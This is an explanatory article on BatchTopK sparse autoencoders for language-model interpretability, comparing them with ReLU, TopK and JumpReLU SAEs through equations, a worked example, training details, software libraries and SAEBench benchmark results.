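# BatchTopK sparse autoencoders and how they compare with TopK and JumpReLU

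## Sparse autoencoders up to mid-2024: ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and dates their use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

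Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed BatchTopK, a method for training SAEs, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). It changes only how an SAE chooses which directions to use for a given input. Three earlier designs, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, each made this choice differently and are named after the function they used to make it.

### From neurons to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Interpreting this vector one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in Anthropic's own small language model that responds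 to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts was superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features (concepts) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, as long as few features are active at once. When there are many more features than neurons, the average neuron must respond to several, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Superposition may not be the full explanation, since Bricken and colleagues also found neurons that mixed concepts in models built to have no superposition.

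If superposition does hold, each activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, and the job is to recover the list of directions. On its face that is impossible, because there are far more unknowns than measurements. What rescues it is the assumption of sparsity, that only a few of the unknowns differ from zero. An SAE makes the attempt in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder turns that back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

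$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is latent $i$'s direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of each active latent's direction times its activation. A latent is part of the SAE, whereas a feature is something the studied model represents, and whether a given latent matches a feature must be tested by experiment. Dictionary sizes vary widely, and Bricken and colleagues used 512 to 131,072 latents to decompose a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activations.

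Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Its general form has three terms, though not every design uses all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The sparsity term $S$ penalizes the use of many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The auxiliary term mainly serves to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Reconstruction and sparsity trade off because a close approximation is easier with more active latents.

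Researchers therefore compare SAEs on a pair of numbers at least. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and it measures sparsity. For the quality of the reconstruction there are two common measures. Normalized mean squared error (NMSE) divides the SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

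A normalized reconstruction error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Cross-entropy (CE) degradation is how much the language model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the original activation $x$. Lower is better for both metrics.

Neither number is easy to interpret on its own. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss that zeroing the activation would add, but GPT-4's resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. They also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one latent per token, by assigning a latent to every possible activation, but would reveal nothing.

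### ReLU SAEs and shrinkage

The SAEs of 2023 used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Their sparsity term was the L1 norm, the sum of the latent activations. Penalizing the number of active latents would have been more natural, but a tiny change in a weight almost never changes that number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The L1 norm falls smoothly as activations shrink, so it gives training a usable gradient. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the small Pythia language models with the same kind of loss. In both projects, the decoder directions had a fixed length. Otherwise, training could have reduced the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

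The L1 norm has a fault of its own. It charges for the size of each activation as well as for the number of them, so training makes the activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work through the simplest case. Suppose one feature is present with true strength $g$ and one latent represents it with activation $a$. The loss is then

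$$(a - g)^2 + \lambda a$$

and its minimum lies at $a = g - \lambda/2$, not at $a = g$. With $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ the latent reports half the true value, even though a perfect reconstruction was available. The amount lost is the same whatever the strength of the feature. Weak features therefore lose the largest share, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ vanishes altogether.

Wright and Sharkey then measured the effect in SAEs for six layers of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. In five of the six, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that even an unbiased reconstruction is somewhat too short whenever it leaves some error, so not all of the shortfall is shrinkage. Their remedy, the Gated SAE, has an encoder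 with one part that determines which latents are active and another that estimates how strongly, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the first part.

Rescaling the activations after training was a repair that needed less compute. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, added a scaling factor for each latent and retrained the decoder without the penalty. Squared error fell by about 9%, and the language model recovered about 24% of the predictive performance, measured as perplexity, that it had lost through using the SAE.

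### TopK SAEs: a fixed number of latents per token

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, for example, the encoder computes 32,768 values for each token and discards all but 32, and the decoder adds up 32 directions. The idea came from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which trained autoencoders this way on images of handwritten digits and toys. L0 equals $k$ by construction, so the user can set it directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. The loss also has no L1 term, which would push the surviving activations down.

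Gao and colleagues tested this last point by taking trained SAEs, fixing the set of active latents for each token, and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be larger than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, as shrinkage predicts, but not for TopK SAEs. In tests on the language model GPT-2 Small, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Avoiding shrinkage is still a reason to choose TopK SAEs, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopted them for it.

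Dead latents were the harder problem. A latent outside the top $k$ for a token contributes nothing to that token's reconstruction and gets no gradient from it, so a latent that never reaches the top $k$ never learns. Makhzani and Frey had found that with small $k$, training reinforced the units selected early and left the others unchanged. They therefore started with $k = 100$ and gradually lowered it to 15, so that every unit could be trained. Bricken and colleagues, whose ReLU SAEs also had dead units, periodically reset those units to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Larger dictionaries have more dead latents, and in one of the OpenAI experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died.

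Gao and colleagues used two countermeasures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detected the same direction that it wrote. They also added an auxiliary loss, which works as follows. Training flags a latent as dead once it has gone, typically, 10 million tokens without activating. For each token, the SAE makes its normal reconstruction and leaves a residual error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then picks the dead latents with the largest values for that token, usually 512 of them, and uses those alone to reconstruct the error. Calling that second reconstruction $\hat{e}$, the auxiliary loss is

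$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

and it enters the total with a weight $\alpha$ of about 1/32. The dead latents thus get a gradient again, and it pulls them toward whatever the living latents fail to capture. The weight is small enough that the main reconstruction still dominates training. The extra computation was about 10%, and in the SAE with 16 million latents only 7% were dead.

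TopK gives every token exactly $k$ active latents, regardless of how much its activation contains. The OpenAI paper lists this first among its limitations and calls it "likely suboptimal". Changing the rule after training only partly solved the problem. Gao and colleagues replaced TopK in a finished SAE with a fixed threshold, which let the number of active latents vary from token to token. The threshold matched TopK at L0 values below the one used in training but did worse above it. Training on two values of $k$ at once removed this gap but made reconstruction slightly worse at the original $k$.

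### JumpReLU SAEs: a threshold for each latent

A month later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Each latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, learned during training. If the encoder's value $z_i$ is above $\theta_i$, it passes through unchanged; otherwise it becomes zero. Whether a latent is active doesn't depend on the values of the others, so one token may activate ten latents and the next a hundred.

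JumpReLU's advantage over plain ReLU is clearest for a noisy latent, whose value is high when its feature is present and low, but often still above zero, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the true activations by the same amount, causing shrinkage. JumpReLU's threshold removes the false positives without changing the true activations. The paper's argument for JumpReLU over TopK was mostly that it takes less compute, since it needs neither a partial sort of all the latents nor an auxiliary loss.

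The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

This is the count that the ReLU SAEs had avoided because it has no useful gradient, and the thresholds make the difficulty worse. Nudge $\theta_i$ a little and, for almost any single token, neither the reconstruction nor the count changes at all. The way around it is to consider the average loss over all tokens. A small rise in $\theta_i$ does switch latent $i$ off for the few tokens whose values lay just above the old threshold, so the average changes smoothly even though the loss on each token jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope:

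$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the threshold. The expectation inside the bracket is how much the reconstruction error on those tokens would rise if latent $i$ did not fire, and $\lambda$ is how much the penalty would fall. Training lowers the threshold when the rise in error is larger than $\lambda$ and raises it when the rise is smaller, so the threshold settles where the two are equal.

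In practice, no token in a batch falls exactly at the threshold, so training averages over the tokens within a narrow window around it, which is 0.001 wide in the paper's experiments. This method is a straight-through estimator, which keeps the jump in the forward pass but substitutes an artificial slope inside the window in the backward pass. The gradient estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

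Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran their tests at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters, using 131,000 latents per SAE. At a given L0, JumpReLU matched or slightly outperformed TopK on CE degradation. Five human raters judged 405 latents in no fixed order and found those from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the JumpReLU design a "mild improvement". Nearly all of their published evidence came from Gemma 2 9B.

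JumpReLU gave up direct control over L0. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active latent, but the resulting L0 also depends on the model, the layer and the dictionary. Someone who wants an L0 of 32 has to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that comes closest. The DeepMind team did this for its human ratings, picking the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann and colleagues object to the extra training and to the resulting comparisons between SAEs with different L0.

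*Jumping Ahead* does describe a variant that targets a chosen L0. It replaces the sparsity penalty with $\lambda(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and on one layer of Gemma 2 9B it produced SAEs with an L0 close to the target and similar reconstruction quality. As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so it penalizes any token whose L0 differs from the target, even when the average is right. This discourages the variation between tokens that the thresholds were meant to allow.

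In July 2024, TopK let researchers set L0 directly but gave every token the same number of active latents. Standard JumpReLU let that number vary between tokens, but researchers had to reach a target L0 by trial and error. Gao and colleagues had already written that they would have preferred to constrain only the average L0 and let the number vary between tokens.

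## July to December 2024: the BatchTopK method and its first tests

BatchTopK constrains only the average L0, as Gao and colleagues had wanted to do. It uses the same encoder, decoder and auxiliary loss as the TopK SAE, but it keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations across the whole training batch instead of the $k$ largest on each token.

### The algorithm

Suppose a batch holds $n$ tokens and the dictionary has $m$ latents. The encoder produces a table of activations with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and BatchTopK then takes three steps:

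1. Flatten the table into a single list of $n \times m$ numbers.
2. Keep the $n \times k$ largest numbers and set the rest to zero.
3. Restore the shape of the table and decode each token from its own row.

With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, the list has about 50 million entries, of which 131,072 survive. That makes 32 per token on average, but no single token has to have 32. Barez and colleagues write the rule as a choice among all sets of $nk$ token-latent pairs. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$, the SAE keeps the set with the largest sum:

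$$S = \arg\max_{|S'| = nk} \sum_{(i,j) \in S'} z_{ij}$$

The loss is the reconstruction error of the whole batch plus the auxiliary loss for dead latents. As in TopK, it has no sparsity term.

A small example with three tokens, five latents and $k = 2$ shows what the change does. Six activations are kept in all. If the decoder directions are orthonormal (each has length one and is perpendicular to the others) and the activations are the true coefficients of those directions, dropping a latent adds the square of its activation to the error.

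| Token | Activations | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 5.0, 0.3 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| B | 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.45 |
| C | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0.6 | 3.0, 2.5 | 8.44 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 6 values | 8.69 | 6 values | 2.95 |

TopK keeps token A's 0.3, which barely affects the error, and drops token C's 2.2. BatchTopK keeps one latent for A, one for B and four for C, which cuts the total error by about two thirds. Token B loses its 1.5, so its error rises from 0.20 to 2.45, but keeping an extra latent for token C instead reduces the total error by more.

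### When the largest activations are the right ones

In the example, no other choice of six activations could have done better. With orthonormal directions and true coefficients, the error is the sum of the squares left out:

$$\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 = \sum_{(i,j) \notin S} z_{ij}^2$$

The sum of all the squares is fixed, so the error is smallest when the SAE keeps the largest ones.

Before BatchTopK, Wang, Wright and Spielman (2015), in *A Batchwise Monotone Algorithm for Dictionary Learning*, limited the total number of non-zero coefficients in a batch of samples instead of the number in each sample. They argued that some samples are harder to approximate than others, and that using many directions on the easy ones is wasteful. They also proved a narrower version of the result above. For a single unit-length direction, with the rest of the reconstruction held fixed, it is best to use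 the direction on the samples with the largest projections onto it.

Their algorithm was much slower than a single sort. It repeatedly moved non-zero coefficients between samples and between directions, in steps that never increased the error. On image patches from photographs of Notre-Dame, with the same total number of non-zeros, its average error was about 13% below that of K-SVD, a standard method that limits the number of non-zeros in each sample. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda do not cite this work.

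In a real SAE, the latents' directions cannot all be orthogonal, since GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions and a dictionary may have 12,288 latents. Two latents with nearly the same direction can both have large activations on a token, although the second adds little if the first is already kept. Keeping a different latent with a smaller activation might reduce the error more. Finding the best set would require comparing combinations of latents. Ranking them individually is an approximation that takes less computation.

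In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) calls this substitute the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, meaning that larger activations matter more for reconstruction. The informal argument is that decoder directions have length one, so a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. A small activation can therefore make only a small difference, provided that the latents do not cancel each other out much. Ayonrinde concedes that some small activations may be critical in particular contexts.

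TopK relies on the same heuristic within each token, and BatchTopK extends it to comparisons between tokens. JumpReLU relies on it less, because it compares each latent only with that latent's own threshold, and latents may differ in scale. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes the possible harm as an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme activations crowd out latents with moderate, more regular ones. It proposes narrowing the latents to a pool of candidates before selecting among them.

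### One price for the whole batch

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in the language of constrained optimization. Both methods minimize the reconstruction error subject to a limit on active latents. TopK has a separate limit for every token, $\lVert z_i \rVert_0 = k$, where $z_i$ is the row of latent activations for token $i$. BatchTopK has only one:

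$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i \rVert_0 = k$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the loss with a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as the price of using up the budget. TopK then has a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each token, and BatchTopK has a common multiplier $\lambda$ for the batch. In simplified form, the two objectives are

$$\text{TopK:}\quad \sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\lVert z_i \rVert_0 - k\big)$$

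$$\text{BatchTopK:}\quad \sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big(\lVert z_i \rVert_0 - k\big)$$

In the worked example, TopK keeps a latent on token A that lowers the error by only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, but drops one on token C that would have lowered it by $2.2^2 = 4.84$. A latent can therefore be kept on A with a much smaller error reduction than on C. Under BatchTopK, every latent kept lowers the error by at least $1.8^2 = 3.24$, and every latent dropped would have lowered it by at most $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Any fixed penalty per active latent between 2.25 and 3.24 would give the same selection on all three tokens.

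BatchTopK is closely related to JumpReLU, whose loss adds the same penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. A JumpReLU user sets the penalty and finds out the L0 after training, while a BatchTopK user sets the average L0 and the batch determines the corresponding penalty. In the orthonormal case, activating a latent lowers the loss exactly when $z_{ij}^2 > \lambda$. The right threshold is then $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for every latent, so JumpReLU's separate thresholds would all be equal.

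Lubana and colleagues drew a less favorable conclusion from the same derivation. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary, but its objective treats that number as a draw from the same distribution at every position in a text. In the two language models they examined, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, an approximate measure of how many concepts are needed to explain them, rose steadily with position. A BatchTopK SAE can use more latents late in a text, but its objective does not favor doing so.

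### A single threshold for inference

Competition across the batch causes a problem after training, when someone who wants to know which concepts are present in a token needs an answer that does not depend on unrelated tokens. In the example, token B kept only one latent because token C was in the same batch. B would have kept three if a second copy of token A had taken C's place. Training batches also mix tokens from many texts, whereas a user may be studying a single passage whose tokens resemble one another.

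Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold at inference, that is, when the finished SAE is in use. They run the SAE on a number of batches, note the smallest activation that survives in each, and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

The smallest activation kept in the worked example is 1.8. If the smallest in a second batch were 1.6, the threshold would be their average, 1.7. From then on, an activation is kept if it is above the threshold, whatever else is in the batch.

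The final model is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold, but it is trained without JumpReLU's sparsity penalty or artificial gradients. Switching to a fixed threshold removes the exact guarantee on L0. Average L0 stays near $k$ on text like that used to set the threshold, but it can drift on other text.

### The July post

Bussmann first described the method in a short post on July 20, 2024, five months before the paper. The work came out of MATS, a research training program in AI safety, where Nanda was a mentor. Bussmann (2024) warned in *BatchTopK* that the result came from a single sweep of training runs and "might definitely be a fluke" of the implementation or set-up. Bussmann shared it anyway because the method had some theory behind it and the group did not plan to investigate much further.

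The sweep covered four dictionary sizes and three values of $k$ on one layer of GPT-2 Small. BatchTopK had lower NMSE and less CE degradation than TopK across the dictionary sizes at $k = 32$, and across the values of $k$ with 12,288 latents. The tests did not include JumpReLU, which had only just come out. They used OpenAI's auxiliary loss, but counted a latent as dead after five batches (about 20,000 tokens) without activating, a much shorter wait than in OpenAI's work.

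Switching from batch selection to the fixed threshold slightly improved the results. This is probably because batch selection already acts as a threshold, but one that varies with the contents of each batch. The fixed threshold is an average across batches, which removes that noise.

The other check swapped the selection rules after training, applying BatchTopK to an SAE trained with TopK and vice versa. Both combinations performed poorly. BatchTopK's advantage therefore depends on training the encoder and decoder with it, not simply on picking better activations from a finished SAE.

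A second use for BatchTopK came from research on whether SAE latents are basic units or combinations of simpler ones. The draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* submitted to ICLR 2025 introduced meta-SAEs, SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such a decomposition should use only about four latents, and the draft reports that JumpReLU performed poorly at that sparsity. TopK was unsuitable because it would have forced every latent to have the same number of parts.

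The draft listed BatchTopK among its main contributions and called it the state of the art for a fixed average sparsity. By the final version, BatchTopK had its own paper, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) no longer mentioned it in the abstract or the list of contributions.

### The December paper

Bussmann and colleagues posted "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" on December 9, 2024 and presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. The paper added a second language model and a comparison with JumpReLU to the earlier tests. The researchers trained the SAEs on activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

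Each SAE was trained on one billion tokens of web text, in sequences of at most 128 tokens and batches of 4,096. The values of $k$ were 16, 32 and 64. The dictionary sizes for GPT-2 Small were 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576. The appendix lists a single size of 16,384 for Gemma, although the main text lists 12,288 for both models. Bussmann and colleagues chose three penalty coefficients for the JumpReLU SAEs on each language model so that their L0 would match the three values of $k$.

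BatchTopK had better results than TopK on both models. At $k = 32$ it had lower NMSE and less CE degradation, and with the dictionary size fixed it also did better at the other values of $k$. The main text mentions no exceptions, but the caption to the GPT-2 results says only that BatchTopK "largely" did better across dictionary sizes.

The comparison with JumpReLU was less one-sided. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower NMSE and less CE degradation at all three values of $k$. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower NMSE at every $k$, but less CE degradation only at $k = 16$. At 32 and 64, the JumpReLU reconstructions were less accurate but harmed the model's predictions less. This can happen because squared error counts every direction equally, while the language model depends on some directions more than others.

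The CE result is arguably the more important of the two for anyone using SAEs to study what a model does, and Gemma is the larger and more recent model. The abstract accordingly calls BatchTopK's performance "comparable" to JumpReLU's. The comparison covers one layer in each of two fairly small models and depends on how well the JumpReLU SAEs were trained. BatchTopK's practical advantage, direct control over the average L0, is easier to establish.

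Bussmann and colleagues also checked whether the number of active latents varied between tokens. In the BatchTopK SAE they examined, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The distribution had a separate peak at the low end, caused by the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the first word of a text. This token carries very little information because no text precedes it, but a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ would still use 32 latents on it.

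The marker clearly illustrates the method but can explain only a little of the improvement. About one token in 128 is a marker, so cutting its latents from 32 to 1 frees roughly a quarter of a latent for each other token. Most of the improvement must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

Nobody had yet tested whether BatchTopK latents were easier to understand than TopK latents. Bussmann and colleagues evaluated only reconstruction, and they expected interpretability to be comparable because the two designs are so similar.

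### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

In November 2024, Ayonrinde proposed almost the same method, treating sparsity as a problem of allocating a limited number of matches between tokens and latents across a batch. A match means that the latent is active on the token. The Mutual Choice SAE removes TopK's limit for each token and keeps the strongest matches across the batch. Ayonrinde describes BatchTopK as concurrent work and "closely analogous" to Mutual Choice, but objects that BatchTopK does nothing for rarely used latents that are still alive.

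Mutual Choice has an extra auxiliary loss that treats "dying" latents as the original auxiliary loss treats dead ones. Ayonrinde had found that latent frequencies in SAEs released by OpenAI roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few latents activating very often and most activating rarely. A latent counts as dying if it is among the rarest quarter and activates less than 60% as often as the fitted Zipf curve predicts for its rank.

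The Feature Choice SAE reverses TopK's restriction by limiting each latent to the tokens on which it is most active. Giving every latent the same quota of tokens worked badly, but quotas that followed Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss. Ayonrinde trained an SAE with Mutual Choice and then fine-tuned it with Feature Choice.

The tests used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with batches of 1,536 tokens and at most 10,000 training steps, far less training than the billion tokens used in the BatchTopK experiments. Both variants preserved the language model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. This supports using a batch-wide budget, especially since the result comes from a different layer and training set-up, but the extra auxiliary loss may explain part of the gain.

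Ayonrinde also reports that Feature Choice left no dead latents, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million. This is largely because the rule guarantees each latent a quota of tokens, so it keeps activating whether or not it represents a feature.

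## From 2025: adoption in SAE software and benchmark comparisons

Several open-source libraries now include BatchTopK, so researchers can train an SAE with it by setting a few options. The libraries' developers mostly treat it as the standard choice for new work, with JumpReLU as the main alternative.

### BatchTopK in three libraries

The dictionary_learning library, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, includes eight tested kinds of SAE, and its developers recommend BatchTopK as a good default. They built the library for quick experiments, and adding a new kind of SAE takes one file of about 350 lines. Training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations takes about six hours on one consumer graphics card and costs about $1.20. Each SAE in the December 2024 tests was trained on five times as many tokens.

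*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the SAELens library, calls BatchTopK state of the art and easy to train. It labels ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs "legacy" and advises most users to choose BatchTopK or JumpReLU. SAELens saves every finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, so a file labelled JumpReLU may hold an SAE trained with BatchTopK.

Overcomplete, a library used mainly for vision models, keeps a running estimate of the threshold during training instead of averaging over batches afterward. It switches to this estimate when the user puts the SAE into evaluation mode, according to the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE* page. The default momentum is 0.9. If the update takes the usual form, each new batch gets a tenth of the weight in the estimate, and the last ten batches together get about 65%.

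In SAELens, $k$ is the average number of active latents per token, but in Overcomplete it is the total for the batch, so users who switch between the two libraries need to convert it. To get an average of 32 active latents per token in a batch of 4,096 tokens, a user would enter 32 in SAELens and 131,072 in Overcomplete.

### JumpReLU is harder to train

Decode Research also considers JumpReLU state of the art and "potentially even superior to BatchTopK", but warns that it may be harder to train. BatchTopK's sparsity depends on one setting, $k$, while Barez and colleagues list three for JumpReLU: the penalty coefficient, the width of the window for the artificial gradients, and the initial threshold.

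SAELens offers two versions of the JumpReLU penalty. Google DeepMind's original counts the active latents. Anthropic's version replaces the count with a smooth function of each activation:

$$\sum_j \tanh(c\, z_j)$$

With decoder directions of length one and SAELens's default of $c = 4$, an activation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.38 and an activation of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.999. The penalty is close to a count for strong activations but still has a useful gradient for weak ones. Decode Research finds this penalty a bit easier to train with, though it has more settings. For the original penalty, the guide recommends training on many tokens, "ideally 2 billion or more", and widening the window if L0 has not started to fall by the end.

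That advice suggests that the December 2024 comparison, which trained each SAE on one billion tokens, may have favored BatchTopK. If JumpReLU needed twice as many tokens, it was undertrained. This inference is untested, and Decode Research was describing its own code. The 2024 researchers had tuned their JumpReLU SAEs to match BatchTopK's L0, so training had not failed in the way the guide describes. Longer training might also have improved BatchTopK. Still, JumpReLU already did better on CE degradation in two of the three Gemma comparisons, and a stronger JumpReLU baseline could only have widened that lead or narrowed BatchTopK's lead elsewhere.

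Groups that train SAEs at scale have mostly stayed with JumpReLU. Anthropic uses it, and so does Google DeepMind in Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and in the 2025 successor for Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2. Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK. Tuning is more worthwhile for a large laboratory whose SAEs will have many users than for someone training a few SAEs for one project, who gains more from setting L0 directly.

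Barez and colleagues recommend JumpReLU to researchers with time for extensive tuning, because it had the best reconstruction at equal sparsity. They base this on *Jumping Ahead*, which compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs but not with BatchTopK.

### SAEBench

The first tests of BatchTopK had measured only reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a trial version of a broader benchmark, SAEBench, in December 2024. The full study, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025 with new SAEs and eight metrics:

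| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a short description of a latent which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a single latent detects a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language |
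| Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its job |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit to the latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, and leave its language alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents harms the detection of that concept only |
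| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology but keeps other knowledge |

The researchers trained over 200 SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The seven designs were ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka BatchTopK and P-anneal, a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training. They trained each design with three dictionary sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

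The designs differed most on Gemma with the largest dictionaries. There, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction at L0 below 100, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, the differences largely disappeared, though P-anneal and ReLU still did worse.

The order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU is surprising because JumpReLU had preserved the model's predictions better at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ in the December 2024 tests on the same layer of the same model. Several explanations are possible, since the two studies differ in dictionary size, training text and amount of training. SAEBench used half as many training tokens as the earlier tests and a quarter of what Decode Research advises for the original JumpReLU penalty. Karvonen and colleagues found that many metrics were near their final level after 50 million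 tokens, but they checked this only on TopK and ReLU SAEs.

BatchTopK led in reconstruction but not on the other metrics. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues write that TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal SAEs were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark. This fits the 2024 researchers' expectation that BatchTopK and TopK latents would be about equally interpretable. ReLU, the weakest at reconstruction, had the best sparse-probing scores at L0 above 200.

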